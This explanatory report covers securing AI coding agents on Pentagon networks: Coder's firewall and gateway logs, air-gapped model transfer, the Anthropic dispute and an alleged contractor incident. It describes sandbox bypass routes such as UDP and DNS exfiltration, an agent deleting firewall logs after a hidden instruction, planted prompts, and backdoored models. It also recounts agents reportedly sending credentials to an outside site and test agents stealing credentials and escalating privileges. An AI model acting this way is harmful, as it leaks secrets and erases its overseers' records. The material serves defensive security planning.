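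Coder offers two ways to confine the agent. The first creates a separate network space in Linux and intercepts all web traffic, but it needs administrative privileges. The second uses Landlock, a Linux security feature, and needs no special privileges. Coder rates the second as easier to bypass and acknowledges that it cannot control UDP, a type of traffic that could carry data out. UDP control for the first is still "in-progress". Administrators should also keep the built-in substitute for DNS, the internet's address lookup service, because an agent can hide data in the names it looks up.

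Limits like these are common. GitHub's *Customize the agent firewall* warns that the filter on its coding agent covers only processes the agent starts through its command-line tool, and that sophisticated attacks may bypass it. A program handling CUI should therefore also enforce the same list on network equipment outside the workspace.

Coder says in a marketing post, *Why Sovereignty in Defense No Longer Means Air-Gapped Infrastructure* (2026), that its platform restricts every agent's network access by default. But according to the company's documentation for Coder Agents, the agent has full internet access from the workspace unless the template restricts it. Buyers should rely on the documentation and test it by asking an agent to fetch a harmless outside page.

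Coder is phasing out the firewall in favor of broader sandboxes that also isolate the kernel and secrets. SiliconANGLE's *Coder introduces governance stack for hybrid human/agent development teams* (2025) reported the firewall's launch in December 2025 under the name Agent Boundaries, which Coder has since changed. The move to sandboxes is probably an improvement, and it fits NVIDIA's advice. But a program whose ATO documents rely on the firewall will have to update them about a year after the product appeared.

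On an air-gapped Secret network, where agents already can't reach the internet, the list keeps an agent working on one program from reaching other programs' servers, whose data its user may have no need to know.

### The gateway and its records

Coder's AI Gateway, formerly AI Bridge, sits between coding agents and the models. Developers authenticate with their Coder login or token, and the gateway calls the model provider for them, so they don't need provider keys. Administrators can see which person's account made each call and can set an approved list of outside tools. The Coder token still needs protection, because anyone who steals it may be able to call the models in that developer's name.

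For each call it intercepts, the gateway records the user's last prompt, the number of tokens, the model's reasoning and every tool request, according to Coder's *Monitoring*. The list doesn't include what the tools returned, so a log could show that the agent asked to read a file without showing the file's contents. Some requests pass through to the provider without being intercepted and recorded this way. The gateway identifies the type of agent from a label that the agent's software supplies, a method Coder describes as best-effort.

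The default retention period for the records is 60 days. If an inquiry started three months after a leak, the records from that time would be gone, so a Pentagon program should export them or keep them longer. It should also be careful with the optional tracing feature, which can send details of requests to another server without encryption even if the administrator enters a secure address.

Austen Bruhn, Coder's architect for defense and national security, wants agencies to send such logs to the systems they already use to detect attacks. In the sponsored article *Builders at the Frontline*, Bruhn argues that agencies should assume an agent could be compromised and treat it as a possible insider threat. The advice is sound even though it comes with a sales pitch, and it requires that agents be unable to alter or delete the logs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe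 an update agent that deletes a company's firewall logs because a malicious insider hid the request in an ordinary instruction and the agent's permissions allowed it. Coder's firewall streams its audit log to the control plane, and investigators should rely on that copy rather than any file in the workspace.

The gateway's log, like Kiro's prompt logs, is sensitive and needs protection. On a Secret network, the agency should also divide the log by program to preserve need to know.

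### After the workspace is gone

Long-lived workspaces accumulate downloaded packages, cached passwords and files from old projects. NVIDIA recommends creating a new environment for each task or rebuilding environments on a schedule, such as weekly for virtual machines. This removes the leftover data, along with anything an attacker planted in the old workspace, before the next agent starts.

Deleting a workspace doesn't delete data that has already left it. Coder keeps the full conversation in its own database, so an agent can resume in a new workspace from the last saved branch. But if that branch contains a planted instruction, the agent will read it again there. And if a developer mistakenly pastes classified text into a chat on an unclassified system, the text stays in the database after the workspace is deleted, and possibly in the gateway's log and at the model provider.

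Deleting a workspace too soon can also destroy evidence. After a blocked request to a suspicious address, the security team may want the files the agent was working with. A sensible policy would be to delete workspaces automatically after normal jobs but keep any with an open alert until someone has copied the disk.

### One upgrade, request by request

Suppose an unclassified personnel application at IL4 uses an open-source library for reading dates, and a developer asks an agent to upgrade it. The agent runs in a terminal inside a Coder workspace, behind the firewall, and sends its model calls through the gateway. The firewall's list allows GET requests to the program's package mirror, an internal server with copies of approved packages. It also allows GET and POST requests to the application's repository. The agent has its own repository token, which lets it write to new branches but not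 to the main branch.

| Agent's request | What decides | Result | What the records show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the package from the public registry | Network list | Blocked | Firewall: denied, with the workspace, its owner, the full address and the time |
| Fetch it from the internal mirror | Network list | Allowed | Firewall: the same details, plus the rule that allowed it |
| Read a settings file that might hold a database password | Template and file permissions | Depends on what the template put there | Gateway: the tool request; firewall: nothing |
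| Push the change to the main branch | Repository server | Refused | Firewall: allowed; repository server: refused, under the agent's name |

In the second row, the firewall checked only the address, not the package, so it would let in a malicious package from the mirror. Its log also doesn't record whether the download succeeded.

In the third row, reading a file involves no web request, so the network list does not apply. If the file contains the password and the agent can open it, the password goes to the model with the next call. A short-lived test password would limit the damage, and leaving the password out of the workspace would avoid it. The security team can at least see from the gateway's record that they should change the password.

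Git, the standard system for tracking code changes, sends pushes for every branch to the same web address and names the branch inside the request. A firewall rule that lets the agent push to its own branch therefore also lets through a push to the main branch. The repository server then accepts or rejects the push, so an investigator who read only the firewall's log could wrongly conclude that a rejected push had worked.

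The agent's identity matters most here. If the agent had used the login of a senior developer who may push directly to the main branch, the server would have accepted the change without review, and the log would show a routine push by that developer. Blocking direct pushes for everyone would prevent this, and programs should do so whatever identity their agents use.

The agent could also stop and ask the developer to approve each exception. NVIDIA recommends requiring a new approval every time, because an attacker can later exploit one that persists. But both NVIDIA and NIST warn that people who see too many requests start approving them without reading. NVIDIA therefore recommends sorting requests in advance. An organization bans some actions, lets the agent edit most project files freely, allows a few specific exceptions, and requires a person's approval for anything else. In the upgrade,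 the agent should be able to use the mirror without asking, and the developer should not be able to approve a push to the main branch.

### The defense deployment

Coder's fullest account of its platform in a secure setting is *Intelligence Agency Accelerates Mission-Critical Development with Governed Cloud Environments*, which describes an unnamed US defense intelligence organization where engineers used to spend days configuring their own machines. The organization put Coder on an air-gapped network in AWS GovCloud and defined its environments as templates. According to the company, setting up a new developer now takes 3 to 5 minutes, and use grew from 10 engineers in a pilot to 50 over several years.

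Coder calls this "500% growth", but going from 10 to 50 is growth of 400%. The setup time is plausible, since a computer can build a workspace from a template in minutes, but it presumably excludes the time needed to get a clearance and an account. Coder quotes nobody from the organization and gives no figures for security incidents or for how much software the engineers produced.

The classification of the work is also unclear. The account refers to "highly classified environments", but GovCloud is only for unclassified data. Coder may be using "GovCloud" loosely, or the engineers may write unclassified code there for classified missions. "Air-gapped" might also be used loosely, to mean a private network that has no route to the internet but sits inside a cloud that other customers reach online.

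In July 2026 Coder described a second defense intelligence platform, with more than 2,500 developers. Mission teams of about 20 people use environments that officials have already approved, so they don't have to certify their own. The Army research team's shared environment has the same benefit, which doesn't depend on AI in either case.

Neither account provides evidence about coding agents. The first mentions them only as something the organization could now adopt. If it does, it will have to consider the joint guidance, which CISA (2026) announced on May 1. In it, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say organizations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never give them broad access to sensitive data. Read literally, this would rule out most agent work on a Secret codebase. The guidance isn't binding, and the Pentagon's later instruction allows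 approved AI tools to handle non-public code. Still, the NSA helped write the guidance, so an authorizing official who approves an agent for classified work should be ready to explain why they departed from it.

### Can one template serve every classification level?

An agency with unclassified, Secret and Top Secret networks would like to write one template and use it unchanged on all of them. Officials could examine it once, and developers would have the same tools on every network. Coder's case study covers only one network, so it provides no evidence that this would work.

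Coder's example template for Claude Code would fail on an air-gapped network if left unchanged. The template downloads the firewall module from Coder's public registry, and its network list allows connections to the customer's Coder server, Anthropic's model service and an outside error-tracking company. An air-gapped network can't reach the public registry or the outside services, so the workspace might not even build. If administrators moved the model to a local server but kept the same list, the firewall would block the agent from calling the model directly.

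The same file could even enforce different rules on two networks. In May 2026, Coder's *Agent Firewall* page said that a rule naming github.com also allowed its subdomains. The current page says that such a rule allows only github.com. Either the software changed or Coder corrected the description. If the software changed, a Secret network still waiting for the new version to arrive by cross-domain transfer would continue to allow the subdomains, and comparing the two files would not reveal the difference.

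A platform team can write one shared template for the tools, file restrictions and workspace lifetime, and keep a short settings file for each network with its addresses, model, identity service and package mirror. Officials could then review the template once and concentrate on the settings, though each network's system would still need its own authorization to operate (ATO). After each update, the team should also run the same few forbidden requests on every network to check that they are blocked, because the same template may behave differently on different networks.

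## AI models on Secret and Top Secret networks

A workspace template is useful on a Secret network only once the network has a model for the agent to call. Someone has to bring in that model, the agent's software, and any packages and documentation the agent needs.

### What the network has to hold

A language model consists of a large file of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs it on specialized chips. A model with 120 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 240 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. The chips are harder to provide. A government program can use a model that a cloud provider runs in a region authorized for Secret data. Installing an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own servers takes more work but lets the program control when the model changes. Either way, the program can't add chips from the commercial cloud when demand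 rises, so agents may have to wait.

A lawsuit over Claude, Anthropic's model, produced the best public account of how a commercial model runs in national security systems. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic only supplied the model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor. Once deployed, the model does not change, and Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users type. To update it, Anthropic must train a new model that completely replaces the old one. Cloud providers and the Pentagon run security tests on each new model and compare its answers to realistic prompts with earlier baselines and human responses. This description rests on Anthropic's evidence, which the government did not rebut.

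A model that is never updated remains the version that was tested, but its knowledge becomes outdated. If a library changes in June, a model trained in January will keep calling the old functions. On the internet, an agent can look up the current documentation. On a Secret network, someone has to import the documentation, and it has to match the library version in the package mirror. An agent that reads the manual for version 4 while the mirror holds version 3 will write code that fails.

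Commercial agent software often checks a license, reports usage or updates itself when it starts, and those requests fail on an air-gapped network. The vendor has to supply a version that works offline, and the customer has to import each new release.

Vulnerability data needs the fastest route. A scanner with three-month-old data will pass a library even if researchers published a serious flaw in it last month. A program might therefore import vulnerability data daily, packages weekly and a new model a few times a year.

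### From an unclassified repository to a Secret network

Suppose a Secret application plans cargo flights. Its team writes most of the code at IL5, where the developers have newer models and use invented data. An agent adds a warning for when an aircraft can't reach an airfield without refueling. The agent takes the aircraft's range from public figures and writes it into the code.

After the review and merge, the team packs the source code with its libraries, its SBOM and a cryptographic hash of each file, a short value that changes if the file does. The team sends source code rather than a compiled program wherever it can, because inspectors can read source much more easily. Software scans the package for malware and rejects file types that the transfer rules don't allow. The package then goes through a guard, which passes only data that meets set rules, or a data diode, hardware that lets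 data travel in only one direction. In some programs, staff carry the package across by hand on a disc.

On the Secret side, the team recalculates the hashes. A mismatch may be due to tampering or to a filter that rewrote a file to remove something suspicious, in which case the team has to find out what was removed. The team then rebuilds the application with the Secret network's own compiler and libraries, so that it knows the running program came from the code it inspected. The build can fail for ordinary reasons, such as an older library in the Secret mirror.

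Models cross in the same way, but inspecting them reveals much less. A scanner can check that the file holds only numbers and none of the executable code that some older formats allow. But nobody can read 120 billion numbers and work out whether the model will misbehave when it sees a certain phrase. Testers have to rely on how the model behaves, and they can try only a small share of possible inputs.

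Once the cargo application is running, the team tests it with real data. The new feature rejects a flight that crews make every week, because the aircraft's true range is longer than the public figure. The error message gives the aircraft, the route and the true range, so the message is classified.

The developers at IL5 need to know about the failure, but the log can't go straight back to them. Anything from a Secret network must be treated as Secret until a qualified person has reviewed it. At 1,000 lines an hour, reviewing a 20,000-line log would take half a working week. An agent's transcript is harder to review because it contains the text of every file the agent read. Lines that are harmless on their own can also reveal something classified when read together. Officials have a reason to refuse release, since releasing a log by mistake will get them into serious trouble and refusing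 only slows down some debugging.

So a cleared person usually writes a short description instead. It could ask the developers to move the aircraft's range into a settings file. They can do that without learning the real value, which then exists only on the Secret network. A note asking them to replace the old number with the correct one would disclose the secret.

The team could also fix the code on the Secret network, but the two copies would then differ, and the next release from IL5 would bring the error back unless someone reapplied the fix. The agent at IL5 could not see that change. This problem is probably the best reason to want an agent on the Secret network, where it could read the failed test and the real data.

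### The May 2026 agreements

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon reached agreements to bring more companies' AI onto these networks. The eight companies are Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, SpaceX and Reflection, an NVIDIA-backed startup. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, described them as a mix of open-source providers, proprietary model companies and infrastructure companies.

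Some of the companies with agreements already had contracts, and others were still settling the details, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense. The department did not announce dates or payments. The agreements were not ATOs and did not mean that eight new models were running.

The department said the companies would deploy their products for "lawful operational use", according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*. It also planned to extend GenAI.mil, its unclassified chat site, to IL6 and IL7. There is better evidence that models are in use in Maven Smart System, Palantir's data platform. In June, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on classified systems. By September, Michael was saying that Maven's users liked newer versions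 of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found Grok faster than both, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). His remarks are good evidence that ChatGPT and Grok are in use, but weak evidence that they are better, because he gave no measurements and had led the talks that ended in the break with Anthropic.

### Models, but no confirmed coding agent

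These accounts establish that AI models are on Secret and Top Secret networks, mostly for finding and summarizing information, but none identifies a coding agent there. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that the department used Claude more like a chatbot than an agent, and that it sat on top of existing software and appeared only in certain places. Some program may well be using a coding agent without saying so, because people who work at these levels rarely disclose their tools.

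The closest thing to a public claim comes from a vendor, Cognition. Its *Multiplied engineering capacity for government* appears to list Windsurf, the company's AI code editor, for IL4 through IL6 and for air-gapped networks. It marks the same entries for Devin, Cognition's autonomous agent, as "In Progress". Cognition does not name a classified customer there, and "compliance" with IL6 could mean less than an authorization, which a buyer could check by asking for the authorization letter.

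A chat site on a Secret network would not be enough for a coding agent. The agent has to call its model through an API, an interface that lets one program use another, and may do so dozens of times per task. An unnamed official told Vincent that GenAI.mil has no API access and said, "I can't build agents". But the department trains service members to build what it calls agents on the site, so the official may have meant something more capable.

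### The dispute over Claude

Until early 2026, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be running on the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic had received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, since March 2025. In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

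The Pentagon holds that the government decides, within the law, how the military uses its tools, and that suppliers shouldn't add their own limits. It said in a March statement that it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*). Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation. He took this as a sign that the company might make its software stop working. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief on the department's side, similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that commanders face operational uncertainty when a company keeps control over lawful uses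 of a critical system.

Anthropic said that the Pentagon makes military decisions, but that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It said it had never objected to a particular military operation, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that this included the one Michael had in mind. The restrictions were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. Amodei also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

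On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. It refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, but gave departments that depended on them six months to do so. Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks. Hegseth signed the designation on March 3, and on March 5 the department's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks.

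### Seven months to remove a model

The 180 days ended on September 1. On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He didn't say whether he was counting systems, users or tasks. On October 5 the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, according to the Korean article *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026). The removal took about seven months, a month longer than planned. The National Security Agency, which is part of the department, may be an exception, since it was reportedly using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in the spring.

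Replacing Claude took time because teams had to disconnect it from each piece of software separately, and every replacement needed security reviews. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another is itself simple. Michael said the Maven work had moved months before September. One company runs that platform, which may be why its move went faster than the rest.

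Michael has called it a mistake that the Pentagon was "solely reliant on one model". Anthropic's critics and supporters could both agree with that, since the department would have faced the same seven months of work if Claude had fallen behind its competitors. The defense contractor Lockheed Martin expected little disruption because it didn't depend on a single supplier for any of its work.

Even with eight suppliers, a team still depends on one company if its agent software works only with that company's models, or if its persona files and tests are full of fixes for how one model behaves. Open-weight models help somewhat, because a program can keep running its copy after a contract ends. But a security order can require the program to delete that copy, as the March order did with Claude.

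### Two designations in two courts

Hegseth used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. The results so far are opposite.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | Any person may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
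| Ruling | For Anthropic, August 27, 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, September 25, 2026 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a proper chance to respond. The court noted that Hegseth had also threatened to declare the company essential to national security and force it to supply Claude. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin found this hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. The ruling also struck down Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic.

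The D.C. Circuit majority saw no retaliation, reasoning that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term and that the law does not require a bad motive. The judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a detailed summary of the opinion. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had deceptive acts in mind, not a supplier's open enforcement of its terms. The technology trade association CCIA, which backed Anthropic in the case, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that other contractors now face the same risk.

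The most important technical question in both cases was what a supplier can do to a model already running on a military network. Michael's first memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation. The government later dropped that argument in San Francisco and said its real concern was a "poisoned" update. Lin replied that nothing in the record explained why the department's own tests would miss one. The D.C. Circuit majority put more weight on the updates, because the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" and Anthropic shapes each new version through training.

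Both points have some merit. A supplier without access can't switch off a model during an operation, and the department does test new versions. But tests of a model's behavior can't rule out a hidden flaw, and a military that refused all updates would soon have an outdated model. This is true of every supplier's models, so the technical risk alone doesn't explain why the department excluded only Anthropic. The department says it no longer trusted the company. The courts disagree about whether that was a reasonable judgment or a reprisal.

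On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree. Morse based this prediction on the full court's reversal of three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. For now, the second designation remains in effect. A Pentagon team should therefore not use Claude for unclassified or Secret work, even through an approved tool such as Kiro.

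### What to test again when the model changes

When a team replaces the model behind its coding agent, the developer may not notice much, because the editor, repository, permissions and persona files stay the same. But nearly everything the team knew about the agent's behavior came from watching the old model.

The security paperwork, including the record of which model writes the code, is the simplest part. The team then has to repeat its own tests, roughly in this order:

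1. Tool requests. The new model may use the wrong format for a command, or run commands where the old one asked first. The team should find this out in a disposable workspace with no real credentials.
2. Rules and leaks. A persona file that one model follows closely may have less effect on another, so the team should rerun its leak tests.
3. Hidden instructions. The team should plant some in comments and documentation and see whether the new model obeys them.
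4. Refusals. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that a commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A new model might similarly refuse to edit code for a weapon.
5. Long inputs. If the new model takes in a quarter as much text, the agent may lose the start of a long session, including the developer's instructions.
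6. The validator. The team should check whether it now runs on the same model as the agent.

The team also needs to know whether the new model writes good code for the team's own application. The team can give both models the same 100 old tickets, each with tests that show whether the fix works. Suppose each model fixes 80 tickets, but only 68 of them are the same. The new model then fails on 12 that the old one fixed, and the team should look at those closely. If they all involve the same old programming language, for instance, the team could keep the agent away from that code.

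Kahn worries that reviewers will keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement makes different ones. A reviewer who has learned that the old model often failed to account for time zones will look there first, and might miss that the new model tends to delete error checks. Lowering the agent's autonomy level for a few weeks would be sensible, until the team has measured the new model's rejection rate.

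A team with both unclassified and Secret systems should run the tests on each network. The Secret network has fewer chips, so a model with the same name may be compressed or run with different settings there. The team should also save the old model's results on the 100 tickets before any order to remove the model takes effect, because it won't be able to run the old model for comparison afterward.

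## The reported use of a personal Claude Code account on a Pentagon network

*Accenture contractor's Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network* (Constantin, 2026), a summary of a WIRED article published on October 29, reports that an Accenture contractor connected a sensitive Pentagon system to a personal Claude Code account. The agent then reportedly ran for two months on NIPRNet, an unclassified department network. The public account of the incident rests on unnamed sources. Accenture, a consulting company, told WIRED that the allegations had been "thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit" but did not say who investigated. It also said it had met its legal and contractual obligations. The Pentagon said it does not comment on the status of its networks or systems.

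### What the sources allege

The system holds controlled unclassified information (CUI), and several intelligence agencies use it. The contractor gave the agent their own login so that it could write code and set up cloud servers. The login gave the agent administrative access and let it bypass the normal login controls. The agent wrote code and saved it into the system. Its tasks also required internet access, and while doing them it appears to have sent credentials, passwords and a map of the network to an outside website, which WIRED did not name. The sources say Accenture did not at first report any of this to the government.

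WIRED reported that NIST has flagged the website as high risk and that a flaw there could let hackers steer a coding agent into stealing credentials. NIST publishes severity ratings for software flaws but doesn't normally rate websites, so the site may be a legitimate service for developers that has a serious bug. In that case, the agent might have sent the passwords during ordinary work, for instance by uploading a configuration file, or someone might have exploited the flaw to make it send them. The public account doesn't establish why the agent sent the passwords, and it includes no evidence that anyone used them afterward.

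The allegations are detailed enough for officials to check against network logs, but outsiders can't check them. Constantin notes that The Next Web had not verified the report. Collins (2026), in *It's 100 percent a national security threat*, covered the story for TechRadar a day after WIRED but added no evidence. The headline opens with a quote from one of WIRED's sources and states as fact that data went to the website, while Constantin writes only that it "appears" to have gone. Accenture's denial is broad, but the company has published no findings to support it.

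The allegation about the website is the most alarming and the most hedged, but much of the problem would remain even if it were false. If the agent worked on the system at all, its model calls sent Anthropic's commercial service the files it read and any password the contractor typed into the chat.

### Which rules were in force

WIRED published its article 51 days after DoWI 8430.01 took effect on September 8, 2026, so a two-month episode must have started before the instruction applied. It had probably ended by then too, since Accenture described its investigation as finished. Older rules did apply. The episode cannot have begun before Claude Code was released in February 2025, and by then contractors were already subject to a clause in defense contracts, the Department of Defense's *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024). An incident-handling manual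 from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2012) covers everyone who uses Pentagon networks.

The table assumes that the sources are right.

| Alleged failure | What should have stopped or exposed it | In force at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| Unapproved tool | The system's ATO; DISA's limits on moving CUI to other clouds; DoWI 8430.01 | The ATO and DISA's limits, yes; the instruction, at most near the end |
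| Shared login | Individual accounts and login checks | Yes |
| Administrative access | Least privilege | Yes, but with no binding rule specific to agents |
| Open internet access | Filters on outbound traffic | NIPRNet had controlled access points; their settings are not public |
| Credentials sent to an outside site | The same filters; keeping passwords away from the agent | The duty to protect them, yes; rules for agents were only advisory |
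| Late or missing report | The 72-hour contract clause; the Joint Chiefs' manual | Yes, though the clause may not have covered this system |

### The unapproved tool

For contractors' own systems, the contract clause already restricted the use of outside clouds. If a company intends to have a cloud provider handle the department's protected information, the provider must meet the equivalent of FedRAMP Moderate, a less strict baseline than FedRAMP High, and cooperate with incident reports and forensic work. A personal account can't meet these conditions, because the provider's agreement is with one individual. But the duty applies only if the company "intends" to use the provider this way, and a company could reasonably say it never intended anyone to use a private subscription. DoWI 8430.01 closes this gap by barring non-public information from unapproved AI services, whoever opens the account.

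If the episode took place after early March 2026, the Pentagon's order to remove Anthropic's products also applied. Defense One (2026) reported, however, that the department was still using Anthropic's Mythos model in May. Apart from that order, another company's agent would have raised the same problems.

Detecting such a tool is harder than forbidding it. The Department of War now requires its components to keep automated inventories of commercial software and subscriptions, and to connect them to monitoring tools that detect unauthorized software and "shadow IT" (technology that staff use without approval). An inventory based on purchase records would miss a subscription that a contractor pays for with a personal credit card. A scan of the computer could find the program but might not reveal whose account it uses. The instruction also refers to existing guidance against unapproved click-through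 agreements, which people usually accept when they open a personal account.

### One login with administrative rights

Handing over the login was probably the most serious mistake, because the agent could do little on the system without it. The way the agent got around the login controls is not public. It may have worked inside a session that the contractor had already opened, or used a password or access key for an account that didn't require a smart card. Administrators can fix an account that accepts a password alone, but it is harder to stop an agent from working inside a session that a real user opened properly.

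Setting up cloud servers takes some administrative rights, but writing application code usually doesn't. A separate agent account, like the one described earlier, could have let the agent write code without those rights. Least privilege was a standard security requirement long before coding agents existed, but no binding rule required an agent to have its own account, and paragraph 3.6 of the new instruction still doesn't.

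Experts took a similar view of a larger incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most experts interviewed for Nextgov's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026) said agents had not made the government's security practices obsolete. The agents had stolen credentials and raised their own privileges, as human intruders do. The comparison is imperfect because the contractor reportedly gave the login away.

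The Joint Chiefs of Staff manual classifies a policy breach by an authorized user, such as installing a vulnerable application, as a Category 5 incident, for noncompliance. Unauthorized access to an administrator's credentials is Category 1, the most serious category for real incidents. If both apply, the more serious category takes precedence, so a contractor's policy breach would become a Category 1 incident once an outsider obtained an administrator's password.

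The difference matters because staff must report a Category 1 incident to law enforcement or counterintelligence and rebuild the affected system from trusted media before reconnecting it. A rebuild would be important here because the agent had saved code into the system. If an attacker had steered the agent, changing passwords would keep the attacker from logging in again but would not remove any back door in that code.

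### Two months of outbound traffic

The department could have blocked Anthropic's commercial service at NIPRNet's internet access points. If the contractor gave the agent five tasks each working day and each task took fifteen model calls, the agent would have made more than 3,000 requests in two months. Encryption would hide their contents, but a network monitor can usually identify their destination. It isn't public whether anyone noticed the traffic or whether the filters allowed the service for some other reason.

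A filter that blocked only known AI companies would have stopped the agent by cutting it off from its model. An allowlist of approved destinations would have done the same and also protected against other software uploading to an unfamiliar website. Code.mil's *Fundamentals for Designing an AI-Augmented Tool Chain* recommends strict control of outbound connections, automatic blocking of unauthorized models, and logs of what agents do. Neither this guidance nor the Department of Defense's 2025 guide to AI cybersecurity risk is binding.

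A stolen network map is harder to make useless than a stolen password. Administrators can change a password in minutes once they know about the theft, but a map stays accurate until someone rearranges the network. An attacker who has a map can also skip much of the scanning that might otherwise alert defenders. The Joint Chiefs' manual treats such scanning as reportable even when it does no direct damage.

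On a Secret network, the contractor's setup would have failed at the first model call. Someone could still bring in an unapproved agent with its own model and give it a login, but the agent could not send files to a public website.

### Whom the 72-hour duty binds

Constantin writes that Defense Department staff and federal contractors must report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours. The contract clause is narrower and binds companies, which must pass it on to subcontractors who handle protected information. It applies when an incident affects an unclassified system that is "owned, or operated by or for, a contractor" and holds such information, or when it affects a contractor's ability to provide support that the contract identifies as operationally critical.

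The public account doesn't make clear who ran the system. If Accenture operated it for the Pentagon, the clause probably applied. If the Pentagon ran it and the contractor only logged in, the clause might not have covered the system itself, though it could have covered a company laptop that held CUI.

The contractor personally had a duty to report in either case. The Joint Chiefs' manual requires military, civilian and contractor personnel who use Pentagon systems to report incidents to their organization and command. The Department of Defense (2023) had also issued a general instruction on cyber incident response well before Claude Code existed. Companies cleared for classified work must also report possible espionage promptly, even on an unclassified system.

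The contract clause's definition of an incident includes a violation of a system's security policy in which an unauthorized disclosure "may have occurred", whether or not anyone intended it. An exposure can therefore count as an incident without proof that an outsider read the passwords. DIBNet's *Mandatory and Voluntary Cyber Incident Reporting*, the help page for the official reporting site, tells companies to submit as much information as they can obtain within 72 hours, even if their investigation is incomplete.

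The reporting deadline is counted from "discovery", which the clause does not define. If a colleague notices the agent at 9 a.m. on a Monday, then on a plain reading the company must report by 9 a.m. on Thursday. But if the company starts counting when an internal review confirms the incident three weeks later, it could report 24 days after the colleague noticed the agent and still believe it was on time.

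Some companies interpreted the word this way, according to officials quoted in GAO's *DOD Cybersecurity* (2022). GAO estimated that 51% of contractors' mandatory reports from 2015 through 2021 came more than four days after discovery, and 20% more than 20 days after. The Pentagon office that receives the reports cannot enforce the deadline. The contracting officer for each contract is responsible for enforcement, but may not learn of an incident unless the company reports it. GAO's figures predate coding agents, but the 2024 version of the clause still doesn't define "discovery".

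Accenture's statement that it met its obligations most naturally means that the events did not happen as the sources describe. It would also be true if the company had found that something happened but did not trigger the clause. The government could help settle the question by saying whether it received a report and who operated the system.

Investigators can also lose evidence when a company doesn't report an incident. The clause requires companies to preserve images of affected systems for at least 90 days after they report, so without a report that period never begins. When someone uses a personal account, the agent's transcript may exist only on that person's computer or with a vendor that has no obligations to the department under the contract.

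New reporting requirements may not help much with personal subscriptions. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes an October proposal to impose such requirements on large AI contractors. The proposal seems to be aimed at companies that supply AI to the Pentagon, and a personal subscription is not a Pentagon purchase.

### Why people use unapproved tools

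The contractor's reasons are not public, but it is easy to see why a developer might be tempted to use a personal account. A subscription takes minutes to set up, while getting a tool authorized can take months. The Pentagon acknowledged the shortage of approved tools in its February 2026 call. Without one, a developer who uses an agent on commercial projects might have to do the same kind of work by hand for the government.

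The alternatives depended on when the episode took place. Before Kiro received IL5 authorization in June 2026, a contractor working with CUI may have had no approved agent, only the chat tools on GenAI.mil.

No public study seems to have measured whether approved tools reduce the use of unapproved ones among defense developers. Approved tools probably do, because they remove the most common excuse and let security staff block the alternatives without stopping useful work. The effect will be smaller if the approved tool has an older model or lacks features that developers rely on. If an agency buys licenses only for its own employees, its contractors will be as tempted as before to use unapproved tools.

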